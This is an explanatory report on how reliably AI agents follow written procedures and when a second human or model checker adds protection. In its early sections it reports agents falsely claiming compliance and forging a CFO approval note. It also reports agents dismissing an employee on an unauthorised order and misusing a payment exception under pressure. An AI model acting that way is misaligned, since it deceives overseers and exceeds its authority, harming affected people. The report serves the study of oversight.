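These failures were selected, so they don't show how often agents fail at easy steps. But models' errors often cluster in different places from people's, so managers who check only the work that people find difficult would miss some of the models' errors.

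### Ticks without the step

After submitting the request, Gemini 3.5 Flash reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Panavas and colleagues found that in nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently claiming it had complied, often citing the sections it had broken.

A model can also skip a step and still get the correct result. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested four models on written business procedures, including one for verifying that a company is what it claims to be. On that procedure, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that had skipped the prescribed checks. An inspector who looked only at the answers would count these as successes. But the checks exist to catch fraudulent companies that look normal, and a model that guesses from appearances is likely to get those wrong.

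*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 final reports by agents that had broken a rule to finish a task. Of these, 60 falsely claimed compliance and 67 disclosed the violation, often with a justification. Most of the others described the action without calling it a violation. The results differed greatly between models. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 reports, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. Another language model classified the reports, and the sample includes only runs in which pressure to finish had led to a violation.

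Some agents also created false records. In one run, Muse Glimmer 30B needed the chief financial officer's signature on a return to a regulator. It added a false note that he had approved the return by email, then submitted the return. An auditor reading the file would have seen an apparently valid sign-off.

A false tick can be easier to detect when an agent makes it than when a nurse does, because software can log every tool an agent uses, while no comparable record shows whether a nurse read a label. Lee and colleagues used these logs and the final state of the system to decide whether an agent had broken a rule. However, a log of tool use would not have exposed Claude Opus 4.8's error, because the agent looked up the right profiles and then misread what it found.

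### One fault in every copy

One of Surge AI's handbooks allows only two named people to authorise an involuntary dismissal. In the task, a vice-president who is not one of them emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. It revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. In one trial it went ahead even after searching for authorisation from the two named people and finding none.

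A human resources officer might do the same under pressure from a vice-president. But if a company has several officers, some would probably refuse, and their disagreement would alert a manager to the problem. If one model handles every dismissal, there may be no disagreement, and other companies using that model could have the same fault.

Other machine errors vary from one run to the next. DeepSeek-V3 invented a different birthday each time. In Schabert and Peters' tests, the small model Ministral 3 8B used an average of 20 different sequences of tools per procedure. Running a task twice may therefore expose an invented fact, but it won't expose a rule that the model breaks every time.

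A fault that recurs is easier to find in advance. If GPT-5.5's error occurs in every run, one test would have revealed it. If an error occurs in 1 run in 20, a tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95. But the tester must also think of the situation that triggers it. Someone who tested only dismissals with proper authorisation could run thousands of cases without finding the fault.

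### How reliably agents follow written procedures

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) was an early large test of AI agents on standard operating procedures, the written step-by-step instructions that companies use. It reported average success rates of 27% and 48% for two common agent designs. When the agents had many more tools than they needed, they used a wrong one nearly every time.

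Those figures are out of date. Schabert and Peters quote later results on the same benchmark of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In their own tests in July and August 2026, Kimi K2.5 both reached the right answer and broadly followed the procedure in 85.5% of runs, although the researchers had rewritten the procedures to make them clearer. They also found that in one part of the benchmark, a faulty barcode tool meant that following the procedure faithfully gave the wrong answer in 41% of cases, so some agents may have lost marks for doing so.

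More recent tests are harder or test different things. *MANTRA* (2026) checks the individual actions an agent takes as well as the result. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) uses customer-management software and includes tasks that explicitly prohibit some actions. Lee and colleagues built scenarios in which an agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule.

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nandi and colleagues, 2025 | 1,811 tasks in 10 fields | Average success of 27% and 48% for two agent designs |
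| *MANTRA*, 2026 | 285 tasks, six models | No model reached very high compliance |
| Panavas and colleagues, July 2026 | 65 tasks, 824 pass-or-fail conditions | The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every condition in 36.2% of runs |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 2026 | 165 tasks with a prohibition, out of 555 | Agents broke no prohibition in 91.2% of runs |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | 97 scenarios, 12 open models | Agents broke a rule written in a document in 32.2% of runs, or 43.6% under pressure to finish |

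The 36.2% score understates how often agents meet individual conditions, because each of Surge AI's tasks has about 13 and an agent must meet them all to pass. An agent that met each condition independently 92% of the time would pass only about 35% of tasks. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed condition per run, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%. They object to this leniency because the missed condition is often the approval or hold that matters most. Scores are also rising quickly, as the highest in June 2026 was 21.9%.

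The most common failures vary with the test. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, most agents that failed tasks with a prohibition had left required work undone. Surge AI's agents also obeyed people who lacked authority, skipped checks or ignored their results, and lost details of rules during long tasks. Lee and colleagues' violation rates are high partly because they designed the test so that agents could keep the rule only by leaving work unfinished. The rates therefore don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

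The published scores compare models only with one another, so they can't show whether an agent is worse than the staff it would replace.

### Rules in a manual

Organisations put most of their rules in documents and expect staff to apply them without being reminded. Lee and colleagues tested this arrangement with AI agents by changing where the rule appeared. In one version of each scenario, it was in an internal document that the task referred to, and in another, the user stated it in the request. Agents under no pressure to finish broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in the document and 4.7% when the user stated it.

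AI agents that broke a document rule had usually read it. When agents under pressure to finish broke such a rule, it had appeared on their screen in 99.1% of the runs. In a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87. Agents usually broke the rule to meet the user's goal. A reading list or a signed statement that the agent has consulted the manual would therefore do little to prevent these violations.

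The pressure was mild by human standards. The agent was told to finish the task and, if it stopped early, got up to six automated messages telling it to continue. This raised violations of document rules to 43.6% and of user-stated rules to 8.5%. Half of the added violations happened before any automated message arrived.

In one scenario, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. Gemma 4 12B tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, but the payment software rejected the attempt. The model then stopped and reported that the payment was awaiting a signature. After the second automated message, it used an exception meant for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, even though it had just noted the exception's purpose. When the user stated the two-signature rule, the model refused to make the payment throughout all six messages.

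The software blocked the forged signature but not the misuse of the exception, which required only a typed reason. Such options depend on staff being reluctant to put their name to a false reason. Agents used such options in 52 of the 178 violations that Lee and colleagues examined. Software that checked whether the bank had returned the payment would turn the exception into a forcing function. Panavas and colleagues similarly recommend enforcing critical rules outside the model, with code that blocks the forbidden action.

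Agents also exceeded their authorised scope outside simulations in 2026. Lee and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on one incident in which agents trained to be persistent increasingly turned to forbidden methods when they could not solve a task.

Models differed so much that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so their figures don't cover the proprietary models that many companies use.

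### Giving an agent a checklist

A clearer procedure can help an agent. Schabert and Peters rewrote procedures to name the exact tool for each step, give numerical thresholds, and cover unusual cases. With these changes, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83%. Adding words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" without these details made almost no difference. Some of the gain came from answers that the model inferred without doing the checks. If only runs that followed the procedure are counted, the rate rose from 61% to 78%.

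They then ran 15,475 trials to compare two ways of delivering the rewritten procedures. Either the agent received the whole procedure at the start, or software released one step at a time and waited for the agent to report each step complete.

| | Whole procedure at the start | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that followed the procedure, by model | 76–95% | 95–99% |
| Right answers without following it, as a share of all runs | 2.1–4.5% | 0.2–0.3% |

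"Followed the procedure" is a generous label, since an agent earned it by using at least half of the expected tools, in any order. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, step-by-step delivery lowered the figure for two of the four models, from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. They caution that the benchmark doesn't specify which tools each task needs, so the stricter measure is also unreliable. The software also marked a step complete when the agent reported completing it, so false ticks can go unnoticed unless someone checks the tool log.

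Accuracy improved only for the weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, which gave right answers while following the procedure in 67.5% of runs, up from 61.0%. The three stronger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of overall accuracy, partly because they could no longer take shortcuts that happened to work. Step-by-step delivery also cost two to three times as much to run. It helped most where agents had been skipping steps, but hurt performance in some procedures with many branches, where an agent needs to see what comes later.

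An agent that sees only one step at a time can't compensate for a badly written procedure. In pilot runs of a customer-service procedure, two steps led agents to mark cases as "escalated" before considering whether the cases were already resolved. Agents given one step at a time scored 14 points lower than those given the whole procedure. The record of each step showed where these agents went wrong, and after an AI tool reordered the decision, the gap fell to 4 points.

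## When does a second checker add protection?

People and AI agents both let errors through, so an organisation may want a second checker whichever of them does the work. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors, they will together miss 5% of 5%, or 1 error in 400, only if the second is no more likely than usual to miss the errors that the first one missed.

### How two miss rates combine

Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of errors that the two checkers miss. For each error, give a checker a score of 1 for missing it and 0 for catching it. Both have missed the error only if their scores multiply to 1. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

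share missed by both = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + covariance.

The covariance is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the checkers tend to miss the same errors. It is negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

Two checkers can tend to miss the same errors even if neither influences the other. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that some cases are harder than others, so a failure by one system is evidence that the case is hard and that the other will fail too. Suppose each checker has a 1% chance of missing each of 90 easy errors and a 41% chance of missing each of 10 hard ones. On average, each checker misses 5 of the 100 errors, and both miss about 1.7 of them (90 × 0.01² + 10 × 0.41²), nearly seven times the 0.25 you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

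If the second checker has trouble with a different 10 errors, the two together miss only about 0.09, although each still misses 5 alone.

A more accurate second checker can add less protection than a less accurate one. Suppose the first checker misses 5 errors in 100. A colleague with the same training misses 4, but all 4 are among those 5, so 4 errors remain. A less careful checker who misses 20 in 100, independently of the first, leaves an average of 1 of those 5.

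The less careful checker may still raise more false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby point out that when either of two systems can trigger an action, the pair misses fewer necessary actions but may take more unnecessary ones. Suppose the 100 errors are among 10,000 items, and the second checker wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 correct ones. Staff would have to re-examine 198 correct items to find 4 more errors.

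### Putting a number on dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have formulas for dependence, which is how much more likely a second checker is to miss an error because the first one missed it. Swain and Guttmann set them out in 1983 in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. In the formulas, *N* is the share of errors that the second checker misses when working alone. The last column of the table applies them to 10,000 items with 100 errors. Each checker working alone misses 5% of errors, so 5 errors pass the first check.

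| Dependence | Chance of a second miss after a first | With *N* = 5% | Errors that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 5% | 0.25 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 9.75% | 0.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 18.6% | 0.9 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 52.5% | 2.6 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite all five equations as *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*, where *N* is the second checker's normal probability of failure and *a* is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. The formula is an average of certain failure and normal performance, with *a* as the weight on certain failure. If both checkers miss equally many errors, *a* is also the correlation between their misses. If each misses 5% of errors, even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the number that get through both checks.

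The formulas also imply that the second checker's skill matters less as dependence rises. Under high dependence, cutting the second checker's miss rate from 5% to 1% reduces the surviving errors only from 2.6 to 2.5. Keeping the miss rate at 5% but lowering the dependence from high to low reduces them from 2.6 to 0.5.

These weights are based on judgement rather than measurement. Yang and Park report that the weights have no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park's preliminary estimates come from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, *a* ranged from 20% to 100%, always above the handbook's "moderate" level. However, each estimate rests on one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials. All eight pairs had at least one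 double failure, which favours high values. The study also covered successive actions in one scenario, which may differ from one person checking another's work.

An organisation could estimate the dependence between its checkers by planting known errors in the work. Suppose the first checker misses 40 of these errors, and a second checker, who normally misses 5%, misses 12 of those 40, or 30%. Then *a* = (0.30 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 26%, which is between moderate and high dependence. But a checker who misses 5% of errors has to see about 800 to miss 40, so measuring dependence takes far more data than measuring a miss rate.

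### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers tried to get this kind of protection through N-version programming. Several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Predictions of very high reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

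Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

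Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have implied only about 126 such inputs.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with other people. By contrast, Knight and Leveson's examples of uncorrelated faults were typing the wrong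 letter in an expression, which looks like a slip, and forgetting to give a function a value, which looks like a lapse.

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote them as blaming a casual classroom process and inadequate testing, and conjecturing that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. In one of their own experiments, the critics removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting the programs, and found only one pair of identical faults.

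Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part and the development method was close to the critics' own. That study also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

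The reply in this dispute includes figures that show the method has a large benefit. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 1, given their individual failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby similarly conclude from the wider evidence that different designs improve reliability on average, but that engineers can't calculate the reliability of a particular pair by multiplying the two failure rates.

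More testing may not remove the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cite a later study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. A hospital that plants errors to test its checkers could have the same problem if its staff plant only the errors they can think of.

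### Do language models share blind spots?

Two language models, like two programmers, may make the same mistakes, and the models may also share training text, designs and even an earlier model from which both were built. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

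Matching wrong answers are a particular problem if a second model works out its own answer and staff investigate only disagreements. Suppose the first model gets 100 questions wrong, and the second gets 40 of those wrong too. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 40 questions, staff miss 24 errors, while the other 76 produce a disagreement.

These percentages don't show how often two models are wrong together, so they can't replace the covariance in the formula. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who got the same questions wrong might often choose the same wrong answer too.

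Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. Using models from two suppliers doesn't guarantee independent answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

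They then used some models to grade others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It also underestimated stronger models, because it sometimes marked their right answers wrong. Goel and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Kim and colleagues report that this measure also showed that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that model graders favour models like themselves.

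The models in these studies are now old, and newer results are less uniform. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested whether models could verify that an agent's work met each requirement on a list. On average, the errors of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. The paper concludes that good verifiers are not interchangeable, even when their overall scores are similar.

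Two models can have a low overlap in errors and still not be independent. If overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all the errors that either model made, two independent models that each err on 10% of items would overlap by about 5%. If each erred on 30%, they would overlap by about 18%. An overlap of 16% could therefore mean considerable dependence or none, depending on the models' error rates. The errors also include false alarms, which waste time but don't let a bad item through. On programming tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements.

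In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), by contrast, a second grader added little as a backup. The paper compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster graders, and found that both tended to err on the same items. Even at a high effort setting, the language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model, Jev, had made with confidence.

The graders also agreed with one another more than with the human raters' labels. The human raters may have followed conventions missing from the instructions, so that graders reading the instructions literally all differed from them in the same way. Alternatively, shared training may have given the graders the same flaw in reasoning. The paper's data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is correct, clearer instructions would help more than another grader.

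Using a different model for a second open-ended review seems to make the findings modestly more varied. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that findings overlapped by 52.2% when the same model wrote both reviews, and by 37% to 46% when different models did. It presents this as a description, not a test of whether errors are correlated, and two reviewers can raise different points but still both miss the most important error.

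### When a model reviews its own work

Having a model check its own work is often the cheapest second check. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models were worse at correcting an error in their own output than the same error when it came from outside. The average gap, which the paper calls the blind spot, was 64.5%, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%.

The models had the information needed to correct these errors but often failed to do so. Forcing a model to produce a word or phrase that signals second thoughts reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The paper links the problem to training text that contains few examples of people correcting themselves. The average comes from 14 models without special training in reasoning, so current reasoning models may do better.

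*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer appears to be its own. This should remove the cue that causes the blind spot, although the paper doesn't measure that directly.

A model that checks its own work in a new session still has the same gaps in its knowledge. *Verification Mirage* (2026) collected wrong answers to questions about medical images from six models. Each model then judged all the wrong answers in a fresh session, without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the other models'. The researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, and the odds of acceptance were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors.

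At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 50% to 79% of its own. A different model would therefore be a better second checker for this task, even if it were somewhat less accurate overall.

### Two people, two models, or one of each

No single study compares all the possible pairs on the same checking task, but the available measurements give some idea of what to expect.

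| Pair | What researchers measured | Why it may not apply to checking |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 joint failures where independence implied about 126 | People wrote the programs that failed, and weren't checking anyone's work |
| A person and a model | LeGris and colleagues found correlations of 0.30 to 0.34 between people's and models' success on the same puzzles | They were solving puzzles, and these are correlations between success rates, not individual misses |
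| Two models | On those puzzles, the correlations were 0.49 to 0.82. Kim and colleagues found matching wrong answers in 42% and 60% of shared failures | The models were solving puzzles or answering questions, and many are now old |
| A model and itself | *Verification Mirage* found 2.3 to 8.5 times higher odds of accepting its own wrong answers | This is checking, but only of answers about medical images |

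The puzzle results are the closest to a fair comparison, because people and models attempted the same puzzles. The results suggest that a person and a model will often make a more independent pair than two models. They don't show that such a pair catches more errors, since that also depends on how many errors each checker misses.

A person can also expose an error that two models share. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), people and models agreed closely about whether an answer contained the right number, but less closely about why a wrong answer was wrong. Comparing the models with people showed which way the models' judgements leaned, which comparing the models with one another could not show. A second person was needed to tell whether a disagreement came from the model or from an unclear category.

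All this assumes that the person reaches an answer before seeing the model's. Someone who sees the model's answer first may simply follow it, a tendency called automation bias. Checks between two people lose their independence in much the same way when the second person already knows the first person's answer.

### Ways to make checks more independent

Hiding the first checker's answer is usually the easiest improvement to make. It prevents the second checker from agreeing out of deference or habit, but it doesn't make hard errors easier to see. The students who wrote the 27 programs weren't allowed to discuss them, and still made the same mistakes.

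A second checker who works from different information can catch errors in the material that the first one relied on. For example, a nurse who starts from the patient's weight and treatment plan may notice that a prescription is wrong, which comparing it with the syringe twice would not reveal. Software versions written from the same specification can likewise share its errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites research that identifies ambiguities and omissions in specifications as an important source of shared faults.

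A shared input can undermine two otherwise different systems. Airbus uses different designs for safety-critical flight controls, and Littlewood and Rushby know of no critical failure in systems built this way. But they blame a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, on a poor method of filtering false spikes out of sensor data. The filtering software had no backup of a different design.

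Two checkers who have the same information can catch more errors if they use different methods. A programmer who compared the angles directly would not have repeated the cosine mistake. For a drug dose, one pharmacist could calculate the volume from the prescription, and another could work backwards from the volume in the syringe to the dose per kilogram. This protects against an error in one calculation, but not against a wrong weight that both pharmacists use.

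Making the second method much simpler than the first can also help. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a simpler hard-wired backup, and either can shut down the reactor. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code is free of faults, but the backup might be simple enough to have no design fault that would ever cause a critical failure.

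Littlewood and Rushby prove that multiplying is legitimate in such a case. Let *p*A be the chance that the complex system fails when needed, and *p*B the chance that the simple one is imperfect. If the simple system is perfect, it always acts. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex one does. The chance that both fail is then at most

*p*A × *p*B.

Sizewell's main system was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If, for illustration, there were a 1% chance that the backup was imperfect, both systems would fail together at most once in 100,000 demands. This calculation ignores random hardware faults and treats *p*A and *p*B as known. In practice, experts have to estimate both, and whatever makes them too optimistic about one system may make them too optimistic about the other.

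The same approach could suit a language model that checks prescriptions. A short program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum would catch far fewer kinds of error than the model, but people could examine it thoroughly enough to have some confidence that it would never let such a dose through. It would add no protection against a dose that was below the maximum but still wrong for the patient.

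Physical measurements can also avoid reliance on the same records. Nuclear protection systems often have separate channels for temperature, pressure and flow, so one measurement may reveal an event that another does not. A pilot who moves the elevator before takeoff and watches it is testing the aircraft directly, without relying on anyone's memory of removing the gust lock. A pharmacy could weigh each finished infusion bag to detect a wrong volume, even if two people and a language model had all accepted the paperwork. Weighing would not, however, distinguish between two clear drugs of the same weight.

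## What happened where a machine took over a check?

Machines have taken over some of the checking of cockpit switches, X-rays and diagnoses. The electronic checklist in a Boeing 777 senses the positions of many switches, so a pilot's word is no longer the only evidence that they are set correctly. Sensing a switch takes no judgement, while reading an X-ray takes a good deal and reviewing a diagnosis takes even more. Of the three, only X-ray reading has a large randomised trial showing that a machine could safely replace a second person.

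### Checklists that sense the switches

Boeing developed its electronic checklist after research in the 1980s found that crews' errors with paper checklists had contributed to a substantial number of accidents. The checklist appears on a cockpit screen. If the system can sense an item's setting, the line for that item turns green only when the item is set correctly. The message "CHECKLIST COMPLETE" appears only when every item is done. If something interrupts the crew, the screen keeps their place. A captain could still say "On" for an air supply that was off, as one did in Dismukes and Berman's study, but if the system sensed that switch, the line would not turn green.

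Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, estimated how many past accidents an electronic checklist would have prevented. Two Boeing employees did the analysis, one who trained airline pilots to use the 777's checklist and one who was an expert in its design. They reviewed several hundred accidents between 1978 and 2001 involving large jets with two-pilot cockpits, and chose 81 for close study.

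For each accident, the analysts estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error (*P*e). They then imagined the same flight with an electronic checklist and estimated the probability that it would have prevented the accident, assuming there had been such an error (*P*v). The estimated number of accidents prevented is the sum of the products:

accidents prevented = Σ *P*e × *P*v.

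*P*e was 1 when a report clearly documented a checklist error, between 0.40 and 0.75 when an error was only probable, and 0 when another explanation was equally plausible. An accident with a *P*e of 0.6 and a *P*v of 0.5 would count as 0.3 of an accident prevented.

The analysts did this for three designs, of which only the 777's existed.

| Design | What it does | Accidents prevented, out of 81 |
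|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone checklist | Keeps the crew's place and shows unfinished items, but senses nothing | 8.3 (10%) |
| The 777's checklist | Also senses many switches and brings up the right checklist when a system fails | 15.2 (19%) |
| The 777's checklist with an alert | Also warns the crew if they haven't completed the takeoff or landing checklist | 19.5 (24%) |

The 777's checklist deals with 14 of the 15 types of error that Boorman lists. The exception is when a crew omits every checklist for a critical phase of flight. If a crew skips one checklist and opens the next, the screen shows the one they skipped. This would probably have prevented a crash in Detroit in 1987, when the crew of an MD-80 skipped the taxi checklist, the only one with an item for the flaps, and went on to the next. They took off without setting the flaps, and 156 people died. But if a crew opens no checklist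 at all before takeoff, the 777's system doesn't remind them until they next use it, which may be too late. The alert in the third design was meant to catch this error.

Alerts can fail too. The MD-80 had a separate system that should have warned the crew that the aircraft wasn't ready for takeoff, but it did not work, and investigators could not determine why.

Boorman acknowledges that the analysts were "not unbiased" and that nobody had tested their estimates experimentally. The analysts also knew how each accident had ended, which can make prevention look easier than it would have been. But they probably missed some accidents that involved checklist errors, so the true total could be higher. A more basic problem is that the method can count only benefits. Accidents that happened with paper checklists can't include any that an electronic checklist would have caused, for example if crews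 looked at the switches less carefully once the system checked them automatically.

The differences between the designs are probably more reliable than the totals, because general optimism would have raised all three estimates. Adding switch sensing and a link to the aircraft's warnings nearly doubled the estimated benefit of showing the checklist on a screen. This comparison still isn't neutral, because one of the analysts specialised in designing the integrated version.

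### Barcodes and cameras

A barcode scanner compares the codes on a drug's package and the patient's wristband with the electronic order. ISMP considers this more reliable than a second person's check. But the scanner will accept a harmful dose if a doctor ordered it, as would a nurse who only compares labels. It will also accept a correctly labelled syringe that someone filled from the wrong vial, because it checks only the label.

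Scanning protects patients only if the nurse scans the right things at the right time. Suppose a nurse keeps a printed copy of a patient's code on the drug trolley because the wristband is too creased to scan. The software will then record a match even if the nurse gives the drug to the patient in the next bed. A manager who looked only at the scanning records would see perfect compliance. To find such workarounds, someone has to watch nurses give drugs, as the researchers did at the Australian children's hospital.

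A camera could check the step where someone draws a drug from the vial into the syringe, which barcodes on finished syringes don't check. A learned model would read the vial's label during this step and compare it with the syringe's label. The model might misread a label partly hidden by a hand, whereas a scanner normally either reads a code or doesn't.

False alarms could also be a problem, because drawing up the wrong drug is rare. Suppose that 1 syringe in 1,000 contains the wrong drug, and that the camera has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 syringes, it would catch 99 of the 100 errors but also flag 999 correct syringes. Staff would see about ten false alarms for each error it caught, and might start ignoring all the alarms.

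### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Lancet* in January, reports the trial's main result.

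Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each woman's mammograms for cancer risk. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the system as Transpara 1.7.0. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer.

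*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That is roughly 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, which fits the 44.3% reduction in reading found in an earlier analysis of the trial.

The earlier analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of cancers found doesn't show how many the radiologists missed, so the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some interval cancers are visible on the earlier mammogram, while others start or become visible only later. Random assignment should make the second kind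 about equally common in both groups, so a large difference in the total would suggest that one method missed more.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This design suits a method that saves work, which can be worth adopting even if it finds no more cancers. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate at least 1.2 times that of double reading.

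| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening narrowly passed the test because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20. With a quarter as many women and the same rates, the interval would have been roughly 0.5 to 1.6, and AI-supported screening would have failed the test.

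The trial is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AusDoc's headline, that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, overstates the result. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 against 89), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

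The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but two years of follow-up can't show how many women benefited from earlier diagnosis. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Combined with the sensitivities, they imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. Screening with AI found about 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

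The trial also can't show which part of the AI's help mattered. The system chose which mammograms got a second reader and also helped radiologists examine the images, so the single reader had help that neither radiologist had under double reading. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praised the trial's size and design but noted that it took place in one country and used one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A less experienced radiologist might need the second reader more.

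*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection also rose with AI in Denmark, from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens. In a German study of 463,094 women, it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These results make it less likely that the Swedish detection figures were peculiar to Sweden, but detection rates don't show how many cancers were missed.

### A language model that reviews a clinic visit

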